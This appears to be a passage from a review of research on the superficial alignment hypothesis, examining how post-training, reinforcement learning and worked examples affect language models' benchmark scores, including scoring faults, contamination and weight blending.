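Disagreements about the superficial alignment hypothesis are often about what counts as superficial. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that accuracy on mathematics, programming and other tasks keeps rising with the number of tuning examples, roughly as a power law, instead of levelling off after a few, and presents this as evidence against the hypothesis. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues reply that a model may need only a little information to get a good score, even if it needs much more to get its best score.

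They therefore measure the length of the shortest program P that reaches a given score δ on a task when it has access to a model's weights w:

C(δ | w) = min {length of P : score of P using w ≥ δ}.

The length includes the compressed size of any prompt, training examples or new weights in the program, but not the model itself. A prompt and a round of tuning can then be compared in bits. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the results are upper limits on it.

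A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough for the 32-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 to reach 72.2 percent on GSM8K. Without adaptation, none of the three base models tested scored above 29.6 percent. Prompts were generally the best of the very short programs, but longer programs containing training data or new weights scored higher. The 7-billion-parameter version needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference.

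These results fit the hypothesis because post-training made high scores far easier to reach. But post-training also raised the highest score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could obtain with any program, short or long. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the best result rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Part of the gain may come from practice, because the developers had included the training data for both tests in post-training.

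*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of the internal activity of models as they judge a text, also partly supports the hypothesis, because post-training left the knowledge in place but changed more than the format of the answer. The study reports that researchers could swap the representations of the text between base and post-trained versions, from the middle of the network onward, without changing the judgment. However, post-training had changed how the models drew on the text when processing the question, starting in the early layers, and had made some judgments worse.

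### Reinforcement learning and new abilities

LIMA and URIAL concern tuning for conversation. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. To test whether this adds abilities, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 5 percent, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 96 percent. Training that raises p to 90 percent would be a large practical improvement, but the base model could already find the solution.

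*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes from such tests that the base model already contains all the trained model's reasoning paths. In a small example from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training corrected a model's answers to 29 GSM8K problems, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. However, longer training seemed to modestly improve the reasoning itself.

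Other results fit this account less well. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version given enough attempts, but a 32-billion-parameter one never did. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of programming puzzles where a model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts, then solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. That model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't compare a base model with a tuned one, but it is still good evidence that post-training can produce an ability the model couldn't practically use before.

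Tuning a model to answer single questions helpfully mostly makes its existing abilities the default. A thousand-token prompt can produce much of the same behaviour, and the facts in the answers come largely from pre-training. Tuning does more when a task requires practice, and long enough reinforcement learning can probably add abilities, at least by combining simpler ones the model already has.

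The evidence is much weaker for long conversations, since MT-Bench stops after two turns, and for agents that carry out long tasks, which none of the prompt experiments tested. It is also weak for refusals. Adding five examples to URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 out of 5, but the test used only 200 prompts and no users who kept asking after a refusal. Apart from GPT-4, all the base models tested with URIAL had published weights. Outside researchers can rarely repeat the comparison on the strongest models, because companies seldom give them access to the base versions.

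## Worked examples given to models that already reason

School mathematics was once one of the best cases for few-shot prompting. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that models solved more problems when the examples in their prompts included a chain of thought, the reasoning steps written out before the answer. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then found that adding "Let's think step by step" could get models to write out such steps without examples. Developers have since trained models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning, and many models now write out their steps without being asked.

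Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether worked examples still help models that already reason. They used the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, which typically take three or four steps, and 5,000 harder problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. All the models were instruction-tuned, and most came from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families. With or without examples, the prompts asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it.

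### A scoring fault on GSM8K

Examples at first seemed to improve the models' reasoning on GSM8K because they helped the scoring script find the right number. The script, part of an open-source testing framework called OpenCompass, took the last number in the output as the answer, whether or not it was inside `\boxed{}`. Suppose a model correctly writes `\boxed{18}` and then adds that Ann earns this amount on each of 7 days. The script would take 7 as the answer and mark it wrong. The examples ended with "So the answer is" and a number, and models that had read them tended to end the same way, so the last number was more often their answer.

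Xiang Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the number in the box, and the zero-shot prompt then scored higher than all the others. This first comparison favoured the zero-shot prompt because they had corrected only its scores, but the later tests used the new script for every prompt.

In a masking test, the researchers replaced the question in each example with "xxx", then also the worked steps, and finally the closing phrase. Accuracy fell at each stage, and with everything masked it returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level. Some of the gain remained when only the closing phrase was left. That phrase contains no mathematics, so it can only have helped with the format, which the old script had rewarded.

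Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, quantify the same kind of fault. They tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K, averaging over ten random selections of examples, and scored each solution in two ways. The first used a script that looked for a number after "####", the marker used in GSM8K's own solutions. The second asked the model to state its final answer as a single number. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 88.6% with no examples.

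| Examples | Number after the marker | Same solutions, final number requested | Answers the marker script could not read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 86.9 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 85.8 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 87.6 | 39.9 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 86.4 | 16.1 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 4.6 |

The first column rises by 78 points between one example and sixteen because the model was learning where to put its answer. The solutions themselves were slightly worse with sixteen examples than with one.

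### Results with the scoring corrected

With the new script, Xiang Cheng and colleagues compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing eight examples. They chose the examples in seven ways, including at random, by similarity to the question, and by taking those with the most reasoning steps. Whatever the method, examples mostly left the scores about the same or lowered them. LLaMA3.1-8B did marginally better with eight examples, which the researchers attribute to chance.

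They also varied the number of examples given to the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. On GSM8K, choosing the examples with the most steps sometimes beat the zero-shot prompt, but only by around 0.2 points, or about three problems. On MATH, where the models had more room to improve, they scored lower with nearly every set of examples than with the zero-shot prompt.

To check whether the examples had been too easy for these models, the researchers replaced them with solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning one trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to reason at length before it answers. Its solutions were so long that the prompts included at most four. Both models' solutions generally worked better than ordinary examples, and six from Qwen2.5-Max raised Qwen2.5-72B above its zero-shot score on MATH. Overall,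 though, the benefit over zero-shot prompts was small or absent.

Damaging the examples also made little difference in most settings. Xiang Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. The 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half the text missing. These changes were more severe than the random-label tests in classification, which left the inputs readable. The researchers conclude that strong models tend to ignore the content of worked examples and rely on the instruction.

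"Ignore" is probably too strong, because the paper's own error counts show that examples changed many answers. On GSM8K, LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same problems. The examples corrected 92 answers and spoiled 91 others, together about 14 percent of the test. Any small change to the prompt might have a similar effect, so this doesn't show that the model learned from the examples. But it does show that the shot gain can be near zero even when many answers change.

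### Which models still gained

Worked examples significantly improved the scores of LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B. Xiang Cheng and colleagues had corrected the scoring for these models too, so the format can't explain the gains. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples, although it has less than a quarter as many parameters as the older Qwen-7B. Size is therefore not the main difference, and neither is instruction tuning, since all four models had received it.

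The researchers suspect that the newer models were trained on far more step-by-step reasoning, and so no longer needed examples of it in the prompt. This is plausible, but models from different years also differ in the amount and quality of their other training data.

Pushkin and colleagues found a similar contrast between models of about the same size. Mathstral-7B, which Mistral trained specifically for mathematics, reasoned in steps when given only the problem, while Llama-3.1-8B sometimes stated an answer first. In one problem about mixing fruit drinks, Llama immediately answered 16 litres, then worked out the correct 15 litres, but went back to 16.

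The next table shows the three models' percentage accuracy on GSM8K. Each few-shot figure is the best result from any number of examples between 1 and 16, which slightly favours few-shot prompting. For the last column, each model wrote its own examples after the sentence "Let's think step by step", and the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers.

| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | GSM8K's human-written examples | The model's own examples |
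|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |

Adding human-written examples to the problem raised Llama's score by 13 points, but adding a single sentence instead raised it slightly more. The same kind of example lowered Mathstral's score by nearly 10 points. Examples using Mathstral's own solutions caused no such drop, so the loss came from something about the human-written solutions, not from having examples in the prompt. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating an unfamiliar style distracted the model from the problem.

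Their summary overstates the loss for Qwen. It reports a best score of 83.4 percent with human-written examples, 5.2 points below zero-shot, but their full results include the 87.6 percent in the table, only one point below.

### o1-preview on medical questions

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested it on medical exams. They had previously got the best results from GPT-4 on these exams with a method called Medprompt. For each new question, Medprompt finds similar solved questions and shows them to the model with reasoning that GPT-4 has written for them. It then asks the model the new question several times, with the answer options in different orders, and takes the most common answer.

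On MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, o1-preview scored 96.0 percent with no examples, compared with 90.2 percent for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. These are different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of Medprompt's examples. In a test on o1-preview alone, adding five examples significantly lowered its average MedQA score over three independent runs. Earlier GPT-4 models had scored 78.9 percent with no examples and 81.4 percent with five.

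On other medical tests, examples had less consistent effects, though they lowered o1-preview's scores on average. The model also scored below others on some tests. On the clinical knowledge part of MMLU, it scored 93.6 percent without examples, while GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 95.8. On professional medicine, it scored 97.0 to GPT-4o's zero-shot 97.4, and on one practice test for the US licensing exam, it scored 80.7 to the original GPT-4's 81.3.

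Other changes to the prompt still helped o1-preview. A more detailed task description raised scores slightly, and telling the model to reason for longer raised them more. Combining several answers by majority vote helped on every benchmark. So training had not removed the effect of the prompt. Nori and colleagues' conclusion that in-context learning is no longer an effective way to steer such models is broader than their evidence, which comes from multiple-choice medical questions that the model mostly answered correctly without help.

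### Reasoning models given R1's solutions

*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers raised concerns in their R1 paper that reasoning models are sensitive to prompts and that the usual worked examples might lower their scores. DeepSeek therefore evaluated R1 without examples.

One possible reason is that researchers had written those examples for older, weaker models. Wang and colleagues tested this by using R1's own solutions as examples, chosen from a collection of 114,000 for their similarity to each question. They gave these examples to three Qwen3 models and two distilled models, which are smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written reasoning. The questions came from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

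Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, and fell further with more examples. On AIME, one example lowered it by roughly 6 to 16 percent and three by up to 35 percent. On GPQA, one example lowered it by 1 to 5 percent and three by 4 to 8 percent. The distilled models had been trained on reasoning in exactly this style, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their losses, though it may explain Mathstral's result.

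Wang and colleagues blame two kinds of mistake. In one, the model fails to adapt a method to the new problem. One worked example listed pairs of neighbours that a solution had to avoid. The new problem, about people sitting in a row of 16 chairs, ruled out only groups of three, but the model ruled out any two people sitting together.

The other mistake is copying steps because two problems look alike. Their illustration of this is less convincing. After an example that split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with similar sums, the model concluded that two sums in a new problem about divisibility by 22 must each be 18. This is correct, because the digits add up to 36 and a number made from them is divisible by 11 only if the digits in odd positions and those in even positions have equal sums. However, the model left out the requirement that the last digit be even.

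Removing the examples partway through reduced the damage. In one test, the model wrote its reasoning with an example in view, then gave its answer with the example deleted. It did better than when the example stayed throughout, but worse than with no example. In a more elaborate version, the model compared the example with the new problem, wrote down any useful ideas, and solved the problem using only those notes. On AIME 2025, this raised the 7-billion-parameter distilled model's score from 42.0 to 48.0 percent and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 50.0 to 54.0 percent.

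Part of that improvement came from giving the models more computation. With a majority vote over three answers, the same two models scored 46.7 and 51.3 percent. The lessons from the example therefore seem to have added one to three points beyond the gain from repeated attempts.

### Evidence that one example helps

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tested the distilled R1 models on six sets of mathematics problems and found that examples, or the sentence "Let's think step by step", improved accuracy in 72 percent of cases. They compared different numbers of examples on AIME24, the 2024 edition of the same competition, and again found large gains. The table shows percentage accuracy, with "Direct" for prompts that contained only the problem. They left the 8-billion-parameter model out of the one-example comparison.

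| Distilled R1 model | Direct | "Let's think step by step" | 1 example | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 7 billion | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 36.7 | 3.3 | – | 23.3 |
| 14 billion | 6.7 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 33.0 |
| 32 billion | 10.0 | 13.3 | 56.7 | 43.3 |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The largest model solved four more problems with one example than with five, which is weak support for the claim that one example is best. But its rise from 10.0 to 56.7 percent is a gain of 14 problems, too many to attribute to chance.

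The weak point is the direct baseline. For most of the models, that prompt had "Question:" before the problem and "Answer:" after it, which encourages an immediate answer. Many responses on MATH contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, but on AIME24 the models often went on for far too long. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 reflections per problem (such as "Wait" or "let me double-check"), and the smallest model averaged 838.

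Ge and colleagues interpret this as overthinking, caused by training that made the models too sensitive to such words. The models may also have been stuck in loops, since the researchers set the temperature to zero and allowed up to 32,768 tokens for each answer. With five examples, the largest model's reflections fell from 414 to 2.6 per problem. On MATH, correct solutions clustered around 100 tokens, probably because the models were imitating the short solutions in the prompt.

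The 8-billion-parameter model's results support the view that the baseline was at fault. This model was built from Llama, not Qwen, so Ge and colleagues labelled the two parts of its prompt "User:" and "Assistant:", much like a chat. It scored 36.7 percent on AIME24 without examples, well above the 32-billion-parameter model, and five examples lowered its score to 23.3 percent. The different base model may also have contributed to these results.

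Wang and colleagues' zero-shot scores for the same distilled models support the same conclusion. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions scored 42.0 and 50.0 percent on AIME 2025. In Ge and colleagues' zero-shot tests on AIME 2024, both scored 6.7 percent, and adding one example raised their scores to only 23.3 and 36.7 percent. The two competitions differ, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. Most of the gain from adding an example was therefore probably a recovery from a prompt that left the models answering too briefly or repeating themselves endlessly.

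The gain is still meaningful. On AIME24, the example helped the larger models much more than a request to think step by step, so it must have supplied something the request did not, perhaps an indication of when to stop. On GSM8K, the request helped more. It raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 82.7 to 92.0 percent, while five examples raised it only to 83.2. An example can help a reasoning model when the prompt is bad, but these results don't show that it improves on a good prompt.

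Better evidence of a gain comes from ordinary instruction-tuned models. *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 26,698 multiple-choice questions about school subjects and Hong Kong. One example with written-out reasoning raised scores above those achieved with a request to reason, significantly in science and mathematics and slightly in social sciences. Examples without reasoning did not always help. The best model scored 74.8 percent without examples, which left plenty of room for improvement. But a program extracted the answers by matching fixed patterns in the text, so some of the gain could again be due to the format.

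Examples can also help where the question uses a word in a technical sense. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 28 models whether statements such as "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" allow one to "defeasibly infer" that Tweety flies. A defeasible inference is one we would withdraw if we learned, say, that Tweety is a penguin. Few-shot prompts modestly improved some models' accuracy, perhaps by showing which standard of inference to apply. Asking for a chain of thought often lowered accuracy, by an average of 11 points among models that had scored above 75 percent.

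### Tests published in 2026

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) gave models short commentaries on a football shoot-out and asked who had won. Some versions had odd rules, such as scoring by missing the net or winning with the fewest points. The two reasoning models they tested, a 2025 version of R1 and a large Nemotron model from Nvidia, answered every question correctly without examples. With three solved examples that used the same rules, their average scores fell to between 91 and 99 percent, depending on the version. Across all 14 models, the average fell from 94.6 to 81.8 percent.

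The comparison is flawed because the few-shot questions came from the half that the models had found harder. This could account for some of the loss in the weaker models, but it doesn't explain the loss well in the reasoning models, which had apparently already solved those questions without examples. Albright and colleagues don't know why the examples hurt, but suggest that the models were unfamiliar with the prompt's format, which put "Q:" and "A:" before the questions and answers. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did improve, rising from 78 to 98 percent when the lowest score won.

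*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) avoids the problem of near-perfect scores. It reports how often GPT-5 correctly predicted which of two research ideas would work better, at three settings for how much the model reasoned.

| Reasoning effort | No examples | 3 examples | Shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.65 | 57.89 | +0.24 |
| Medium | 59.61 | 59.03 | −0.58 |
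| High | 61.10 | 60.41 | −0.69 |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so GPT-5 had much room to improve, but the examples made almost no difference. Smaller models with 8 billion parameters did better after training on thousands of such pairs, so solved cases evidently contain the information needed for the task. Three examples, the same for every question, were not enough to convey it.

*TextReasoningBench* (2026) reports that four examples typically raised GPT-5.2's scores for sorting texts into categories by 1 to 3 percent, and by nearly 4 percent on a test of sarcasm. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10 percent. On a set of news articles, examples raised its score by 7.75 points when it answered directly and by 1.07 points when it reasoned first. But on one test of classifying questions, its score dropped by about 4 percent.

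Examples help recent models most on a task where the rule is new and the model has little or no chance to reason. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses prompts in which fruit names stand for points in a network, and the model has to name the point two steps to the right. The paper tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus with reasoning turned off or set to low and replies limited to 16 tokens. All three improved substantially when given examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 percent accuracy with 32 examples. A control test showed that the models were not just eliminating the wrong options.

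These are among the most recent models in any of the tests, so the ability to use examples has not disappeared. It is unclear whether the examples would still help these models if they could reason freely, because they might then work out the network for themselves.

### Ceilings, trained skills and narrowed reasoning

Examples can fail to help on easy tests because the model already scores near the maximum, but this ceiling effect doesn't explain why examples sometimes hurt. o1-preview scored 96.0 percent on MedQA, so it could have gained at most 4 points, and probably fewer, since Nori and colleagues note that some of the questions have wrong answer keys or missing information. The ceiling effect doesn't apply to GPT-5's forecasts or to the distilled models on AIME. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* suggests that strong models have little to gain from examples and that examples may also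 interfere with them. Llama 3.3 70B's performance dropped sharply with a few examples and partly recovered with more, which fits interference better than a ceiling effect.

If a model has already learned a skill in training, worked examples should add nothing, but they should also do little harm. Qwen2.5's results on mathematics fit this. Damaged examples worked about as well as intact ones, and examples taken from the model's own solutions added less than a point over asking it to reason step by step. The larger gains in LLaMA2-7B and other models that had probably seen less reasoning in training fit too. But a lack of gain doesn't prove that a model has the skill, since three examples also failed to help GPT-5 with a task it did badly.

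Another explanation for the losses is that examples can narrow a model's reasoning. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) describes problems that a model can solve by recalling a scientific formula. Ten examples with only inputs and outputs made models less likely to use that knowledge. Adding full derivations for related problems with different formulas restored accuracy only partly, to between 62 and 86 percent. When the examples gave the derivation for the test problem itself, models could copy it and scored about 99 percent.

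Sometimes the length of the examples matters more than their content. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports a case where accuracy fell from 68.1 to 26.5 percent when long solutions to difficult problems replaced a random selection of shorter ones. Reducing the number of long solutions until the prompt was as short as before brought accuracy back to about 68.1 percent. The R1 solutions that lowered scores in Wang and colleagues' tests were also very long, and those tests didn't separate the effect of length from that of misleading content.

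Both kinds of interference depend on the model responding to the prompt. A drop in accuracy after three examples shows, as much as a rise would, that training has not fixed a reasoning model's behaviour. In Ge and colleagues' tests, the largest distilled model had learned from R1's reasoning to recheck its work by default, but five short solutions in the prompt almost eliminated the habit.

It is harder to say how much post-training contributed to the gains disappearing. LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2.5 differ in both pre-training and post-training, and o1-preview and GPT-4 Turbo differ in ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Isolating the effect of post-training requires testing the same base model before and after tuning.

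## Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model on few-shot tasks

In 2020, 64 examples raised GPT-3's score on WebQuestions by 27 points. Four years later, five examples lowered o1-preview's score on medical questions. Post-training is one difference between the two models, but comparing them can't show how much it contributed to the change in the effect of examples, because developers changed almost everything else about their models in the same period.

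### What else changed between generations

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and its successors on trillions. Even without instruction tuning, a larger model and more training data can reduce the benefit of few-shot examples, as happened on TriviaQA between the two largest GPT-3 models.

The kind of text in pre-training has changed too. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) notes that the developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data into pre-training, and that StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to resemble question answering. For many other models, outsiders can't tell whether developers did either of these things. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent Llama and Mistral base models may have been trained on other models' outputs.

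Question-and-answer data in pre-training can make a base model behave as if it had been instruction-tuned. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models 500 questions from the MATH competition set with nothing else in the prompt. The Qwen2.5 models answered all of them instead of continuing the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and they call it a nearly pure base model. On five mathematics tests, the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent with the bare question and 23.8 percent with four examples, so its shot gain was −14.4 points before any post-training. The model's pre-training included question-and-answer pairs from chat data, and Liu and colleagues suspect that each question and its answer were joined into one continuous text.

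Later models may also have been trained on other solved examples of the test tasks. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) calls this task contamination and distinguishes it from the better-known problem of test questions leaking into the training data. If a model was trained on thousands of labelled film reviews, asking it to label a new one is not truly zero-shot, even if the prompt contains no examples.

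"Task Contamination: Language Models May Not Be Few-Shot Anymore" compares how 12 models, including five versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, performed on 16 classification datasets, some released before each model's training data was collected and some after. With and without examples in the prompt, the models were far more likely to do significantly better than always guessing the most common label on the older datasets than on the newer ones. Among 51 combinations of model and dataset with no sign of contamination, only one did significantly better than always guessing the most common label.

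Conventionally trained models did about equally well on old and new datasets, which suggests that the newer ones aren't simply harder. A better objection is that more than half of the 51 combinations involve four early models, trained on data from 2020 or before, which may have been too weak for tasks such as judging statements about legal wills. Li and Flanigan also asked models to write out training examples for each task, and later GPT-3 versions could do so for more tasks. However, the examples didn't have to match real ones, so a tuned model that merely understood the task could have invented them.

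In the study's most relevant result for instruction tuning, average scores rose between OpenAI's text-davinci-001 and its successor, text-davinci-002, on datasets from before 2021 but fell on later ones. A general improvement from tuning should have raised both. The study gives good reason to distrust high zero-shot scores on old datasets, but it cannot establish how much of the improvement since GPT-3 came from earlier training on the same tasks.

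Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later measured this better in a comparison of 56 base models, all with five examples in the prompt. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on the knowledge test MMLU, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, than older models pre-trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers then trained all the models on the same practice material, either multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems. The differences shrank to about half a point, mostly because the older models improved so much. The newer models had probably already trained on similar material.

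That practice seems to have taught newer models a type of question more than particular answers. On HellaSwag and ARC, they had no clear advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible endings or answers, but they had a large advantage when the same questions came with a list of lettered options.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's public training data for reworded test questions. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76 percent of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Developers' filters for removing test questions catch few of these, and the best single method removed 6.5 percent. In a separate experiment, they wrote new versions of some questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, and mixed them into training data at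 about the rate they had found in real training data, 4 items in 10,000. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no such duplicates in the data.

They also found at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error the model's developers have since corrected. Contamination can therefore enter during post-training. Comparing a base model with its own tuned version removes differences in size and pre-training, but the tuned version may still have had more training on the test.

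### Blending a base model with its tuned version

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, made this comparison for 18 models with public weights. They also wanted to see what happens between the two versions, but developers rarely publish the intermediate stages of post-training. As a substitute, they blended the finished versions. If W_B stands for the base model's weights and W_I for those of the tuned (or "instruct") model, the blend has the weights

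W(λ) = W_B + λ(W_I − W_B).

The blend is the base model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. If a weight is 0.40 before post-training and 0.48 after, the blend at λ = 2/8 keeps a quarter of the change and sets the weight to 0.42. The same calculation applies to every weight and requires no further training. The researchers tried nine values of λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth.

They tested each blend on 21 few-shot tasks, covering general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, logic and the analysis of financial text. Each task had between 1 and 20 examples, and 12 of the tasks had only one. They also used win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 to measure how well the blends worked as assistants.

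The table shows average few-shot scores out of 100 for six of the 18 models. The last column is the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in points, from the tuned model to the best few-shot blend.

| Model | Base | Best blend | Tuned | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 65.9, at λ = 2/8 | 60.9 | −16.64 |
| Llama-3 70B | 68.5 | 70.4, at λ = 3/8 | 66.6 | −6.02 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 69.0 | 71.3, at λ = 4/8 | 69.8 | −5.30 |
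| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 71.4, at λ = 5/8 | 70.0 | −0.93 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 56.6 | 58.6, at λ = 2/8 | 53.3 | −6.73 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.3 | 57.1 | 59.5, at λ = 6/8 | 58.9 | −1.57 |

Post-training lowered Llama-2 70B's few-shot score from 64.8 to 60.9. Keeping only a quarter of the change in weights raised the score to 65.9, slightly above the base model's. But it also lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.64 points, so the resulting model was a much worse assistant.

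For Llama-3.3 70B, post-training raised the few-shot score by 1.0 point, so it did little or no damage to few-shot performance. Blending the post-trained weights with the base weights, keeping five eighths of the change, added another 1.4 points and lowered the win rate by less than one point. İrsoy and colleagues suggest that Meta may already have gained some of the benefit of blending, because it averaged several versions of the weights when it made Llama 3.3.

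The best few-shot score came at a λ below 1 for all 18 models. This alone is weak evidence that blending helps, because if λ made no difference and the best of the nine values were random, all 18 would still fall below 1 about 12 percent of the time. The size of the improvements is better evidence, since the best blends beat the tuned models by 0.4 to 5.3 points. These figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best λ on the same tasks they used to report the score.

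The blend also beat the base model in every case except Mixtral 8x22B, which did best with no post-training. So a moderate amount of tuning usually helped on few-shot tasks, although some of the gain may come from averaging two sets of weights rather than from the tuning itself.

Llama-2 70B's few-shot loss was also mostly avoidable. A blend of the base and tuned weights at λ = 5/8 scored about 64.5 on few-shot tasks, which was 5.9 percent higher than the tuned model and nearly as high as the base model. Its win rate in conversation was at most 1 percent lower than the tuned model's in relative terms. If one change in the weights had caused both the few-shot loss and the conversational gain, such a blend should not have been possible.

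In nine of the 18 pairs, the base model beat the tuned one. Most of these are older models. The base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 were ahead of the tuned ones, but from Llama 3.1 onwards the tuned versions were ahead. Mistral 7B changed in the same way between versions 0.1 and 0.3. Developers may have learned to tune models with less harm to few-shot performance, or their newer tuning data may contain more tasks like the ones in the test.

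Part of the gap may come from the prompt format. İrsoy and colleagues used plain text in which each question ends with "Answer:", which suits base models better than models trained on chat messages. For some tasks, a program extracted the answer from the model's text, so a chatty but correct reply could lose marks, much as correct solutions did on GSM8K. For most multiple-choice tasks, they avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities of the options.

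The study also has no zero-shot condition, so it measures few-shot accuracy but not the shot gain. Llama-2 70B's few-shot accuracy fell 3.9 points after tuning, but its shot gain could still have grown if its zero-shot accuracy fell by more than that. If its zero-shot accuracy fell by less, or rose, the shot gain shrank.

### Opposite results on GSM8K

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, by Munjal and colleagues, does include both conditions. Besides the base-model scores already mentioned, it reports results for the tuned versions of the same eight models. A problem again counts as solved if any of 20 attempts is right (pass@20). The table shows the GSM8K scores with no examples and with eight.

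| Model | Base, 0 | Base, 8 | Shot gain | Tuned, 0 | Tuned, 8 | Shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 83.25 | −3.25 | 84.84 | 85.82 | +0.98 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.50 | 93.25 | +6.75 | 72.02 | 90.07 | +18.05 |
| Llama-3B | 56.71 | 73.92 | +17.21 | 61.86 | 81.27 | +19.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 | 92.95 | −4.70 | 67.93 | 96.06 | +28.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 96.21 | −1.51 | 67.02 | 97.42 | +30.40 |
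| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 95.37 | +4.55 | 58.15 | 91.51 | +33.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 | 97.12 | +0.53 | 69.90 | 95.83 | +25.93 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 97.88 | −0.98 | 67.63 | 95.83 | +28.20 |

The tuned version gained more from examples in all eight pairs, usually by a wide margin. Munjal and colleagues treated the two versions differently, which could explain this pattern. If post-training caused it instead, the result would reverse the usual account, because post-training would have made models depend on examples that their base versions didn't need.

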